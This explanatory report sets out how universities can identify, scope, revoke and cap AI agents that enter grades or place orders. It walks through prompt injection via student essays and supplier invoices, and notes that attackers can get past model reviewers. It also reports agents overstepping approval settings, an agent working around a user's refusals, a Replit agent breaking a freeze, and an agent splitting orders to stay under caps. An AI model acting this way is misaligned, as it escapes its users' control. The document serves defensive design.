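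6. The agent attaches the access token to each request. When it expires, the agent uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking Rivera again.

Rivera's consent in step 3 matters because it is the only decision she makes. Some institutions had used scripts to accept such requests for users when a tool launched. Instructure stopped this in May 2026 (Instructure, 2026), so users now have to approve the permissions themselves.

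Instructure's *Developer Keys* explains what the scopes restrict. If the agent calls a function that its key does not include, Canvas refuses the request. The main differences from a personal token are these:

| | Personal access token | Token from a scoped developer key |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The user | An administrator creates the key, then each user consents |
| What it can do | Anything the user can do | Only the listed functions, within the user's own permissions |
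| How long it lasts | Up to 90 days | Typically one hour, then renewable |
| What identifies the program | A purpose that the user typed in | The developer key |
| How to stop it | Delete the token | Delete the token, or turn off the key and stop all its tokens |

Two settings can undo much of this advantage. The first is whether a developer key is scoped, because an unscoped key's tokens can reach everything the user can. If an administrator changes a scoped key to an unscoped one, tokens already in use gain this full access too. Rivera could agree to a short list of functions and later have an agent that can do anything in her account. The second setting is the one-hour lifetime, which needs checking. *OAuth2* gives it as the standard, but a newer Instructure reference, also titled *Developer Keys*, describes it as an option that is off by default for keys created through Canvas's programming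 interface.

The token still represents Rivera. The sample token response in Instructure's *OAuth2 Endpoints* includes the user's name and ID number. Canvas can also identify the calling application, because it checks the developer key on every request, but this helps an investigator only if the log records the key with the mark.

### A token that names both the person and the agent

In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and acts on behalf of a named person. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, describes one way to do this, called token exchange. The agent sends the university's login server two tokens, one representing Rivera and one representing itself. The server checks both, checks that this agent may act for Rivera, and issues a new token. Its contents could look like this:

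```
{
  "iss": "university-login",
  "aud": "gradebook",
  "sub": "m.rivera",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-essay-marks-07" },
  "scope": "write-marks-essay-1",
  "exp": 1773284400
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the system that should accept it. The long number is the expiry time, 3 a.m. on 12 March 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The server signs the token, so if anyone changes Rivera's name, the signature no longer matches and the gradebook can refuse the request.

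The history can now contain both names:

```
12 Mar 02:13 | student 4417 | Essay 1 | mark 87 | by agent-essay-marks-07 | for M. Rivera
```

An investigator can conclude from this line that a program with the agent's credentials entered the mark under authority from Rivera. The investigator can also search for everything else the agent wrote, excluding marks Rivera typed herself. But the line does not show that Rivera saw the 87 before the program entered it, and anyone who stole the agent's credentials would leave the same line.

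Identifying a requester as an agent also lets the gradebook apply stricter rules than it would to an instructor, such as refusing all changes after marks are released. South and colleagues illustrate the risk of not identifying agents with the example of a medical agent that logs in with a physician's basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had all of a physician's abilities and gives it a patient's full records, including a video that it can't process. The agent then makes a diagnosis from the text alone.

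Course platforms now have some of the necessary parts. Instructure's newer reference lists token exchange and a method for "service users" among the methods a developer key can use. D2L's *Service Users and Server to Server Authentication for Brightspace* requires a service user for each application that connects to the platform with its own credentials. A service user gives an agent its own name in the system but does not by itself record which instructor the agent is working for.

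A university should be careful with a vendor's claim to support token exchange, because RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the server issues a token that names only the person. The university can test for this by having the agent enter one mark in a dummy course and checking whether the gradebook's history names the agent.

### Proposals for delegating to agents

South and colleagues would go further than token exchange by using three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and states the scope, the expiry conditions and possibly an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. The user signs this third token, so the gradebook would have evidence from Rivera that she authorised the agent, whereas in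 token exchange it relies on a statement from the login server. However, each instructor would need a signing key and software to manage it. The paper, from January 2025, describes a design that builds on existing protocols but is not ready for a university to deploy.

Delegation gets harder when one agent passes work to another, for example if Rivera's agent asks a second agent to read handwritten marks from scanned essays and enter them. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, notes that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that there is a single step from one application to one service. RFC 8693 allows a token to list earlier agents, but the survey reports that no standard format yet exists for a whole chain of delegation. It says that a project on software and AI identity at NIST, the American standards agency, has identified this gap as blocking adoption by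 large organisations. As of the survey, in April 2026, the project had not produced a standard that a university could require from vendors.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes rules for such delegation chains. The receiving system would have to check every step, and no agent could pass on more permission than it held. If Rivera's agent can write marks only for Essay 1, no agent it calls could write marks for anything else. The proposal also recommends a time limit on each delegation and lets organisations cap the length of the chain.

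Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models to outside tools. In January 2025 South and colleagues judged that it offered communication and optional access control but not full identity management. Revisions later that year added authorisation rules based on OAuth. A tool's server must accept only tokens meant for it, and must not forward them to another system. This would stop a gradebook connector from reusing Rivera's token in the finance system. But authorisation remained optional in those revisions, and the rules did not require a token to name both a person and an agent, so a vendor can follow MCP and still leave a history that names only Rivera.

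### What a register of agents must hold

Even a log line with both names is of limited use if nobody knows what agent-essay-marks-07 is. A register of agents connects that name to someone who can answer for it. An entry for Rivera's agent might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | agent-essay-marks-07 |
| Owner | M. Rivera, instructor of record; the department's teaching manager if she is away |
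| Purpose | Enter essay marks that Rivera has already decided |
| Access | Write marks for Essay 1 in one Canvas course; no access to the SIS |
| Credentials | Reference numbers of the developer key and the delegation, but not the secrets |
| Expiry date | 15 May 2026, after final grades are due |

An agent's owner should be a person, with a second person as backup, rather than a shared mailbox, because someone has to be able to explain why the agent changed a mark. The agent's purpose has to be narrow enough that someone can recognise a breach. "Help with grading" is too broad because it would cover almost anything.

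Universities' procedures for Canvas tokens are the closest existing practice. Case Western Reserve University's *Canvas API Access Token Procedure* sets a university-wide standard for requesting and issuing tokens, partly to make approvals auditable. BYU-Idaho's request form lets the university track who has asked for access. However, these procedures record credentials rather than agents, and one agent may hold credentials in several systems.

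A register goes out of date unless someone compares it with other records. A nightly deterministic check could compare the agents' listed owners with the staff list and report any who have left, which would catch agents like those that Delinea's respondents found still running after their creators had gone. A second check could compare the register with the keys and tokens in Canvas and report any that match no entry.

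The second check depends on what the platform reports. In October 2025 an administrator commenting on AlexisNast's post complained that Canvas's token report lacked creation dates and purposes, and did not mark which tokens users had deleted. Neither check would find browser agents, which have no keys or tokens of their own, so the university still depends on staff to report them.

### How to revoke access in every system

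Revocation means ending an agent's access, whether on its expiry date or in an emergency. The University of Missouri System warns that a Canvas token remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it, so changing the instructor's password does not cut off an agent that holds one.

Turning off the agent's developer key in Canvas blocks requests from every instructor who uses that agent. Removing even one scope from the key cancels all its existing tokens, so the agent has to request new ones. To stop the agent for Rivera alone, the administrator has to delete her token and leave the key in place.

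Removing the agent's access to other systems takes separate steps. If the agent can also place orders, someone has to remove its access to the finance system and to any payment card stored on a shopping site. For a browser agent, the instructor has to end her open sessions and remove the extension. The vendor may hold copies of tokens, so the university should ask it to delete them and cancel any scheduled jobs. With signed tokens like the sample above, a system may check only the signature and expiry time, and not whether the login server lists the token as revoked. It may then accept a revoked token until it expires, so token lifetimes should be short.

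After the May 2026 incident at Instructure, Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026) passed on the company's advice that schools replace their API keys and renew their local integrations, external learning tools and login connectors. MOREnet's *Instructure/Canvas Security Incident* told administrators to look for unused keys by checking when each was last used and how many tokens it had issued. A register that already lists each agent's credentials makes this work much quicker.

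Someone also needs the authority to revoke an agent's access without waiting for a meeting. Texas A&M University's *Usage Guidelines, Request Policy, and Review Process* (2025) allows the LMS committee or the owner of the Canvas system to revoke a token at any time. After revoking access, the administrator should use the old credentials to try a harmless request, such as reading a course name, in each system listed in the agent's register entry. If a request succeeds, the agent still has access to that system.

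### Would separate identities create too many accounts?

Some administrators will object that they already have more accounts than they can manage, and that if 1,000 instructors each use a grading agent, the university will have 1,000 more identities to create, review and delete. EDUCAUSE seems to take the general problem seriously. Its symposium *Agents Everywhere*, planned for January 2027, will examine how systems that act independently strain identity and access management.

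The figure of 1,000 assumes a separate account for each pair of instructor and agent. With delegation, a shared grading agent needs one identity and 1,000 delegations, which can expire automatically. With personal tokens, the university would still have 1,000 credentials, and if each lasts 90 days, keeping them all active would take about 4,000 renewals a year.

The stronger part of the objection is about renewing tokens. In the comments on AlexisNast's post, one administrator describes a service account that uploads data from the student information system to Canvas. He argues that replacing its token every 120 days would add a lot of work, and that a forgotten renewal could break important data flows. AlexisNast replied that this was why Instructure had not forced expiry dates on everyone at the time.

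The 90-day limit causes the same problem for instructors. A token created on 24 August expires on 22 November, about two weeks before the end of a 15-week semester, as final marks are coming in. Instructure had originally chosen 120 days for students because that was longer than most courses.

Sharing one account among several agents would save some of this work, but the history would no longer show which agent entered a mark, and revoking the account would stop all of them. A better way to save work is to start with agents that can write to grades or spend money, and to set expiry dates by the academic calendar. Canvas now allows an expiry date on a developer key, after which Canvas turns off the key and expires every token issued under it. An administrator could set the date for a week after final grades are due and renew the key only for agents whose owners ask.

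## Permission scopes for an agent that enters grades

A token that names both Rivera and her agent identifies who is making a request to the gradebook, but not which marks the agent may write. That depends on the agent's permission scope, which states the actions, records, amounts and times it is allowed.

Universities mostly use role-based permissions. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as teacher or teaching assistant, and everyone who holds the role gets all of them. In Canvas, Instructure lists editing grades and viewing the grade audit trail as separate permissions. Attribute-based permissions depend on facts about each request, such as who is making it, which record it affects, the date and the size of the change. Rivera's role determines whether she may edit grades in her course at all, while an attribute-based rule can determine whether her agent may change one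 student's essay mark from 70 to 74 this afternoon.

Roles suit instructors, whose work is broad and varied, but they give agents too much access. An agent that inherits Rivera's role can do everything she can, even if its task is small.

### A rule for one set of marks

Suppose Rivera's course has 200 students. She has marked Essay 1 and wants the agent to enter the marks. Under least privilege, the agent should have no access to the midterm, to her other courses or to the student information system, and no access at all once the marks are in. The rule might read:

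```
ALLOW a request only if all of these hold:
  agent       is agent-essay-marks-07, acting for M. Rivera
  action      is "write mark"
  course      is Rivera's 200-student course
  assignment  is Essay 1
  date        is from 9 to 20 March 2026
  records     number 25 or fewer
  each mark   is from 0 to 100
  each change is a first entry, or moves an existing mark
              by 5 points or less
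OTHERWISE refuse the request and log it
```

The 5-point allowance lets the agent make small corrections, for instance when Rivera finds that she added up a score wrongly. The last line refuses anything the rule does not list, so nobody has to foresee every bad request. If the check cannot read the current mark because Canvas is down, it should also refuse the request, which security engineers call failing closed.

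Suppose the agent makes four requests on 12 March:

| Request | Conditions it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 87 as student 4417's first mark for Essay 1 | None | Allowed |
| Correct that mark from 87 to 78 | Size of change (9 points) | Refused |
| Change the student's final grade from C minus to C | Action, assignment | Refused |
| Replace the existing Essay 1 marks of all 200 students with new ones | Number of records, and size of change for many students | Refused |

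The rule blocks the change to a final grade and the bulk overwrite, whatever led the agent to attempt them. But in the other two cases, it allows the 87, which is the transposed mark from the earlier example, and then blocks the correction.

Raising the allowance to 10 points would let this correction through, but it would also let the agent change a 65 to a 75. Refusing the correction causes little trouble, since Rivera can type 78 herself in under a minute. The wrong first entry is the more serious problem, and no limit on the size of a change will catch it, because an empty cell has no earlier grade to compare with.

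A check against Rivera's own records would catch it. If she keeps her marks in a spreadsheet that the agent cannot edit, the rule can require every mark to match the spreadsheet. But a short script could copy marks from a spreadsheet, so Rivera would hardly need an agent. An agent is more useful when the marks are on scanned cover sheets or in an email from a teaching assistant, but then there is no clean list to check against.

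### What Canvas's own permissions leave open

A Canvas administrator can limit an agent to certain functions by listing their scopes on its developer key. In its documentation, Instructure gives each function its own scope, made up of a method and a web path. Instructure's *Submission Comments* includes this one, for editing a comment on a student's work:

```
url:PUT|/api/v1/courses/:course_id/assignments/:assignment_id/submissions/:user_id/comments/:id
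```

PUT means "update". The terms that begin with a colon are placeholders, which stand for any course, any assignment and any student.

The request that writes a mark uses the same path without the part about comments. Gupta, a teaching assistant at UC Davis, shows such a request in the forum post *Add grade using Canvas Submission API*. The web address contains the course, assignment and student numbers, and the message body contains the mark, 8.0. A scope of this form would let an agent write marks but could not confine it to Essay 1. It also would not restrict the mark or the date, so the agent could enter an 8 or an 80 at any time.

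Canvas also applies Rivera's own permissions, so the agent cannot write to a colleague's course. But if she teaches three courses with 300 students in all and ten assignments in each, her agent can write 3,000 marks even if its task requires only 200. The university could give the agent its own account and enrol it only in the course it is grading, which has 200 students. This would reduce the number to 2,000. The administrator could also withhold access to Canvas's separate function for writing many marks in one request, though the agent could still send 200 single requests.

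Even these limits apply only if Canvas enforces the key's scopes. Canvas does this by default for new keys and shows a warning when an administrator turns enforcement off, according to Instructure's *How do I enable scoping for a developer API key*. Qwickly, which sells course tools for Canvas, tells universities that its product works without enforced scopes and that most of them can set it up without changing the setting. An agent with many functions gives an administrator a reason to turn enforcement off, because the list of scopes must fit within 8,000 characters. Instructure puts the practical maximum at about 110 scopes per token.

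The rest of Rivera's rule therefore needs a check between the agent and Canvas, in a program usually called a gateway. It would work like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call with the course, assignment, student and mark. These are the required inputs of Glama's *canvas_submit_grade*, a published tool for entering Canvas grades.
2. The gateway confirms which agent is calling and for whom, fetches the current mark from Canvas, and takes the date from its own clock.
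3. It applies the rule.
4. If the request passes, the gateway sends it to Canvas with a token that only the gateway holds.
5. It reads the mark back from Canvas and logs the result.

Step 4 matters because an agent with its own token could bypass the gateway and write to Canvas directly. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to edit the gateway's rules. Step 5 guards against the problem Gupta asked for help with, in which Canvas returned a success code but left the grade unchanged. An agent that relied on the code would have reported the mark as entered.

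### An instruction, a second model or a deterministic check

Some ways to try to enforce a limit such as "no changes after 20 March" take less work than building a gateway. The simplest is to put the limit in the agent's prompt. This is worth doing because the agent will then usually attempt fewer forbidden changes. But the model's output also depends on all the other text it receives, and the prompt can't block a forbidden tool call if the model makes one. The freeze that Replit's agent violated was an instruction of this kind.

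Another option is to have a second language model review each tool call before it runs. The second model can check conditions that are hard to write as code, such as whether a comment to a student is insulting. However, it may give different answers to the same request, and Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite research showing that attackers who adapt to such reviewers can get past them.

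Michael and Roesner also found a reviewing model operating where users would not expect one. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it sometimes created a draft without asking. When they asked why, its response was that it had inferred permission from the prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but an instructor who chose the same setting for a gradebook would believe she was confirming every mark, even if the agent entered some without asking.

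If an agent's access ends on 20 March, a deterministic check blocks any grade change it attempts on 21 March, however good the agent's reasons sound. But the check enforces a badly written rule just as strictly. If an administrator types 20 May instead of 20 March, the agent has two extra months of access, with no visible sign of the error.

A university can use all three, provided each has a different job. Ordinary code should enforce any limit that can be written as a name, a number or a date. A second model can then check the requests that pass and refuse any that look wrong, but it should not be able to approve requests the code has refused, because the limits would then be only as reliable as the model.

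### Text in a student's essay

A grading agent may read text written by the people whose marks it can change. Prompt injection is an attempt to influence an agent by placing text in material it will read. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and a student's essay as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A university should therefore assume that a student can influence what the agent requests.

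The student must not be able to influence what the gateway allows. In the design above, the gateway takes the permissions from Rivera's delegation, the old mark from Canvas and the date from its own clock, and it takes nothing from the essay. It must also ignore any explanation the agent attaches to a request, since the explanation may repeat something the agent read. If an essay says that the department has extended the agent's permissions to final grades, the agent may accept this and ask to change one, but the gateway will still refuse, because only Rivera or an administrator can change the rule, through a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

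Several research systems use a model to set permissions based on the user's request and the surrounding context. This is convenient, but if the context includes a student's essay, the student can influence the agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner note that when a model generates the code that enforces a policy, it is still hard to shield that model from untrusted text.

Fixed permissions do not protect the marks inside the scope. If the agent decides marks as well as entering them, a student might include text in the essay that gets it to award a 95, and the gateway would accept that as a valid first entry. The rule limits the damage to Essay 1. An agent that only copies marks Rivera has already decided doesn't need to read the essays, so the university can remove that access and prevent students from manipulating the agent through them.

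### Permission systems that researchers have built

Rivera's rule took some effort to write, and few instructors would write one like it. Researchers have tried to make this easier. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Eight had appeared in peer-reviewed publications, twelve were preprints and one was an open-source program without a paper. All of them pursued at least one of three aims, but none fully achieved all three:

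- Twelve reduced the effort for users, for example by letting them write permissions in everyday language or by predicting what they would want.
- Eleven used a formal specification, in which each policy has a precise meaning that software can check.
- Twelve enforced the policy deterministically. This count includes systems in which the user decides on each action, since no model makes the decision.

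Five systems combined low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combined low effort with a formal specification. Combining all three is difficult because the easiest way to save users effort is to let a model turn an ordinary sentence into a rule, and ordinary sentences are vague. If Rivera writes "the agent may fix small mistakes in Essay 1", something has to decide whether a 9-point mistake is small.

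Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is technically achievable, but a university may not need to wait for one. Its IT office could write a formal rule for entering marks once and have instructors fill in only the course, the assignment and the dates. This would take a lot of effort from the IT office but little from anyone else. It works because entering marks is much the same task in every course, so it would work less well for a general assistant.

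Progent, one of the 21, is close to what that IT office would need. Its users write rules in a small formal language and choose one of three responses to a violation. Ordinary code then applies the rules to each tool call exactly as written. Rivera's rule would need little rewriting, though someone would still have to learn the language. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), who built Progent, reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks to 0% on their test tasks while the agents remained about as useful. That is a strong result against attacks that need a forbidden tool call, but it doesn't apply to an error like the 87, which the rule permits.

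MiniScope asks less of its users, who choose from fixed options like those for app permissions on a phone. It then works out the smallest set of permissions that a task needs, using integer linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. Take a simplified example with invented numbers. An agent has to read the class list and write marks. "View course" allows the first and opens 20 functions in all, "edit grades" allows the second and opens 5, and "manage course" allows both but opens 80. Writing 1 for each permission granted and 0 for each one withheld, the problem is:

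minimise 20v + 5e + 80m, subject to v + m ≥ 1 and e + m ≥ 1

The two conditions ensure that the agent can do both parts of its task. The narrowest solution is to grant "view course" and "edit grades", which opens 25 functions instead of 80. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), who built MiniScope, reported that it slowed agents by only 1% to 6%. But such a method can only choose among the permissions that a service offers. If Canvas's narrowest permission for editing grades covers every assignment, the agent's access will too. Michael and Roesner add that MiniScope's users can change permissions only between sessions, so Rivera could not narrow her agent's access partway through a job.

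The commercial products were further from the three aims. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. Most either asked the user for permission often or let a model decide. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a remote browser, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for it. It used Gmail in that browser without asking, although the ordinary chatbot had to ask. In Claude Cowork, they could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions still had that access when reopened.

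These products change quickly, and the researchers could examine them only from the outside. The finding on agent mode is still a warning for universities, because a browser agent with no permission settings is limited only by what the instructor's login allows.

### What software practitioners want

Many people who already work with agents want tighter limits on them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 56.1% wanted finer-grained controls over permissions or resources. When asked about access, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds.

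The interviews suggest why. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project. The agent changed others as well, which its permissions allowed because they were much wider than the task. Another practitioner refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by some other means, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A list of allowed actions works better here than a list of forbidden ones, as long as every route to the gradebook goes through the gateway.

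The sample consists of volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and it includes no instructors. Instructors have usually had less practice at judging an agent's requests, so they probably need clear limits at least as much as the volunteers do.

People may want finer controls without being able to set them. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote their own rules in advance. The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which put the decision off until the agent was running, and they then approved most of the overreach. This result is a reason to have instructors start from the IT office's template, which would have the refusals built in, rather than each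 write a policy from scratch.

### What IgniteAI Agent may do with grades

Accounts conflict on whether Canvas's own agent, IgniteAI Agent, can grade. The James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* reports that professors can delegate grading to it. According to Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do*, as it stood in April 2026, the Agent "won't modify grades in the Gradebook" and won't grade student work. Instructure lists this as an intentional limit, separate from functions it has yet to develop.

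Instructure's own descriptions cause some of the confusion. *How do I start a conversation in IgniteAI Agent?* lists grades among the things that the Agent helps to "manage", while *Announcing IgniteAI Agent Availability for Admins* uses the more modest phrase "track submissions and grades". The advertising page, *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, claims that the Agent "can do anything you can do in Canvas", which can't be literally true if instructors can change grades and the Agent can't. The specific statement about grades is better evidence than the slogan.

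A second product with a similar name, IgniteAI Grading Assistance, drafts feedback and suggests scores for the instructor to review in SpeedGrader, Canvas's marking screen, as Instructure explained in January 2026. Boise State University's *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* (2026) lists the two products separately, and neither was available there in June. According to Instructure, the Agent can look up grades but not change them, while Grading Assistance can suggest a score that the instructor accepts or edits.

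Instructure does not explain how it enforces the limit. The Agent may have no function for writing marks, or it may only have an instruction not to use one, the same distinction as in the Replit case. An administrator can test the limit by asking the Agent to change a mark in a dummy course and then checking the gradebook. A changed mark shows that the limit has failed, but a refusal is less informative because the Agent may comply with a differently worded request.

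The university has only coarse controls over the Agent. The permission described in Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent* gives an administrator access to the Agent, which can then take any supported action that its user could take. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-03-11)* (2026) show that a university cannot configure the instructors' version separately for a subaccount, the part of Canvas that often corresponds to a department. These settings include nothing like Rivera's rule, which covers a single assignment and specifies dates.

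The Agent's abilities are also growing. In April, Instructure said the Agent could not do complex bulk work. By the summer, ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026) described an Agent that could restructure modules across 50 courses at once. (Instructure paid the writer's travel to the conference.) The limit on grades is deliberate, so it is less likely to disappear as the Agent improves, but a university that depends on it should repeat the test after each major release.

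### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An agent can change grades without editing the gradebook. IgniteAI Agent can move the due dates of several assignments in one session, which can trigger the automatic late deductions that complicated the repair at Alberta. Suppose a student submits an essay on its due date, 12 March, and scores 78 in a course that deducts 2% of the available marks for each day late. If an agent then moves the due date to 2 March by mistake, the essay becomes ten days late and the mark falls to 58.

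Rivera's rule blocks this because it allows only one action, but it has gaps of its own. The agent could add 5 points to every student's mark in eight requests of 25 students each. That would amount to regrading the class, which is Rivera's decision, yet every request would pass. It could also raise one student from 65 to 80 in three steps of 5. The rule fails in both cases because it judges each request alone. Two more conditions would help:

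```
  each change  is measured from the first mark entered
  corrections  total 10 or fewer over the whole period
```

The agent can now raise the student's mark from 65 to 70 at most. A single request to raise 25 marks fails immediately, but if the agent sent the changes one at a time, ten would go through before the gateway refused the eleventh.

The objection is sound, since nobody can list in advance every harmful combination of harmless steps, but it matters less when the agent can do little. An agent limited to one function and one assignment allows few combinations, while an agent with 500 functions allows far more than anyone could review. For agents with many functions, a university can also check outcomes. Each night, a program could list every student whose course total had changed without a new or corrected mark. In the example of the moved due date, every late submitter would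 be on that list by morning.

### Pressure towards unapproved tools

Strict limits may also backfire by driving staff to tools that have none, which are easy to find. PyPI's *A Model Context Protocol server for Canvas LMS integration* (2026) describes a free connector between AI assistants and Canvas, with a bulk grading tool recommended for ten or more submissions. It gives a rate limit of about 700 requests in ten minutes, enough for an assistant to enter 200 marks one at a time in under three minutes. According to Glama, a directory of such tools, the only credential the connector needs is a Canvas token.

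EDUCAUSE's survey does not establish that tight limits push people towards tools their institution does not provide, although more than half of its respondents had used such tools. There is better evidence that limits make people impatient. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and sometimes bypassed permissions altogether.

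That complaint is about interruptions, and a narrow scope need not cause any. Under Rivera's rule, the agent can enter all 200 first marks in eight requests and contacts her only if something falls outside the rule. In the same survey, one respondent wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them all the time.

A university can also close some of the other routes. The University of Missouri System's *Canvas user API token policy* allows tokens for staff only in rare cases and for students not at all. A policy like this would block the connector for most people, but not a browser agent, so the approved route still has to be convenient enough that staff choose it. The university can use the gateway's log of refusals to check this. If the gateway keeps refusing corrections of 6 or 7 points that instructors then make by hand, the limit of 5 is probably too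 low.

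## Spending limits for an agent that buys or pays

The number of students in Rivera's class limits how many marks her agent can enter, but a purchasing agent can keep placing orders for as long as suppliers accept them. Its permission scope therefore has to limit totals as well as single actions.

### Orders and payments

An order commits the university once the supplier accepts it, often weeks before payment. Refusing to pay the invoice doesn't cancel the contract.

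A payment is usually harder to undo than an order. Many suppliers will cancel an order that hasn't shipped, perhaps for a fee, because they want to keep the university as a customer. After a bank transfer to the wrong account, the university depends on the bank and the recipient to return the money, and the recipient may already have emptied the account. Card payments are somewhat safer because the cardholder can dispute them. The main exception is an order for made-to-order goods, such as a scientific instrument, where cancelling may cost nearly the full price once the supplier starts work.

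An agent that places orders doesn't need to make bank transfers. If another agent pays invoices, the finance system should let it pay only those that have passed the three-way match, and only to the bank account already in the supplier's record. An invoice comes from outside the university, so it may contain a prompt injection or a false notice that the supplier has changed banks. If the finance system takes the account number from its own records, neither can redirect the money.

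Any spending cap on an ordering agent should count the value of orders placed, not payments made. Suppliers often allow 30 days to pay, so an agent could order all day without any spending showing up that day. Finance systems already handle this with an encumbrance, which sets money aside in the budget when an order is approved.

### Four kinds of limit

A purchasing agent for the teaching laboratory might have these limits:

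| Limit | Example | An error it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction: the largest single order | $1,000 | 200 boxes of gloves for $9,000 |
| Per period: the total over a day or month | $5,000 in any 24 hours | The same order repeated all night |
| Per supplier: who may be paid, and how much each | Approved suppliers only, $3,000 a month each | An order from a fake shop |
| Per category: what kinds of goods | Laboratory consumables only | A tablet computer |

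The limit per transaction catches the glove order that passed the three-way match. It would miss an order for 22 boxes, which costs $990.

The amount compared with the limit should include tax, delivery and any later instalments. A software subscription at $400 a month is under a $1,000 limit, but a 12-month contract commits the university to $4,800.

Category limits are the least precise. Card networks assign category codes to merchants, not products, so a bank that blocks electronics shops may still allow a tablet from a general online retailer. A finance system that records individual items can be more precise, provided the category comes from the supplier's catalogue. If the agent picks the category, it can label a tablet as laboratory equipment.

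Tight limits can lead an agent to split a legitimate order to get around them. With a limit of $500 per order, the gateway would refuse the correct glove order, 20 boxes for $900. An agent that still has to get the gloves might then place two orders of 10 boxes at $450 each, and the gateway would approve both. The agent needs a permitted alternative, such as holding the order and asking the lab manager.

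### How much an agent can spend before someone stops it

Suppose an agent has a limit of $500 per order and no daily cap. A fault makes it place 40 orders an hour, each for the full $500, and nobody notices for six hours:

$500 × 40 × 6 = $120,000

All 240 orders obeyed the limit. With a daily cap of $5,000, the gateway would have accepted ten orders, which takes 15 minutes at this rate, and refused the rest. In general:

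exposure = the smaller of (limit per order × orders per hour × hours to detection) and (cumulative cap)

Detection time has to include the time it takes to stop the agent. An alert at 2 a.m. doesn't end the six hours if the only person who can revoke the agent's access is asleep. A university can reduce the exposure by lowering the spending limit, slowing the agent or monitoring it more closely, but only the spending limit still works when nobody is monitoring the agent.

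A daily cap also resets, so a faulty agent can reach it more than once before anyone notices. Suppose a fault starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and someone finds it at 8 a.m. on Monday. Without a cap, the agent could have ordered $1.24 million of goods in those 62 hours. A $5,000 cap that resets at midnight would allow $20,000, because the fault spans four dates. A $5,000 cap on any 24-hour period would allow $15,000, because the agent could reach it three times. Adding an $8,000 cap on any 30-day period would limit the total to $8,000.

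The gateway must also handle orders that arrive together. If the agent sends 20 orders at once and the gateway reads the day's total before recording any of them, all 20 could pass, and the agent would spend $10,000 despite a $5,000 daily cap. To prevent this, the gateway has to reserve the money for each order before it checks the next.

The formula gives the most an agent could order. The expected loss is lower because suppliers will cancel some orders and take back some goods, but the maximum is still the right figure for setting a cap. A laboratory that has never needed more than $1,800 in a day could set the cap at $2,500 and halve its exposure with almost no disruption to its purchasing.

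### Orders split to stay under $10,000 at Yale

At the Yale School of Medicine, a limit on single orders failed to stop theft for about eight years. Jamie Petrone, the director of finance and administration for the Department of Emergency Medicine, could approve purchases below $10,000 on her own. Starting in 2013 or earlier, she used the school's money to order computers and tablets, or had her staff order them. She shipped them to a company in another state, which resold them and paid her.

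Petrone split the purchases into orders below $10,000 and falsely claimed on internal forms that the equipment was for needs such as medical studies, according to *Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty* by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut. The office put Yale's loss at about $40,504,200. She pleaded guilty in March 2022 to wire fraud and filing a false tax return. That October, a judge sentenced her to 109 months in prison and ordered full restitution, according to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022).

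If every order was below $10,000, a loss of that size required more than 4,000 orders. The New Haven Independent describes some of them, citing an FBI affidavit. On 24 August 2021, Petrone ordered about $144,000 of Surface Pro tablets from one supplier, split into orders below $10,000, so there were at least 15 orders. From 27 May to 19 August, she ordered about $2.1 million of computer equipment, or $175,000 a week. These totals may include some legitimate purchases, though Petrone estimated that 90% of her computer purchases were fraudulent.

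Several other limits would have caught this pattern:

- **Per period.** If Petrone could have approved only $50,000 a month alone, she would have reached the cap within days in the summer of 2021.
- **Per supplier.** A rule could add up a week's orders from one supplier and compare the sum with $10,000. If the 15 orders were for $9,600 each, the second would have brought the sum to $19,200 and required further approval.
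- **Per category.** Petrone had arranged for Yale to buy around 8,000 iPads and Surface Pros since January 2021. A monthly cap on tablets for one department could have been far lower.

She might have adapted by using more suppliers or having more of her staff place orders. Caps should therefore apply to the department's budget as well as to each buyer. This also applies to agents, since five agents with a daily cap of $5,000 each can spend $25,000 a day from one budget.

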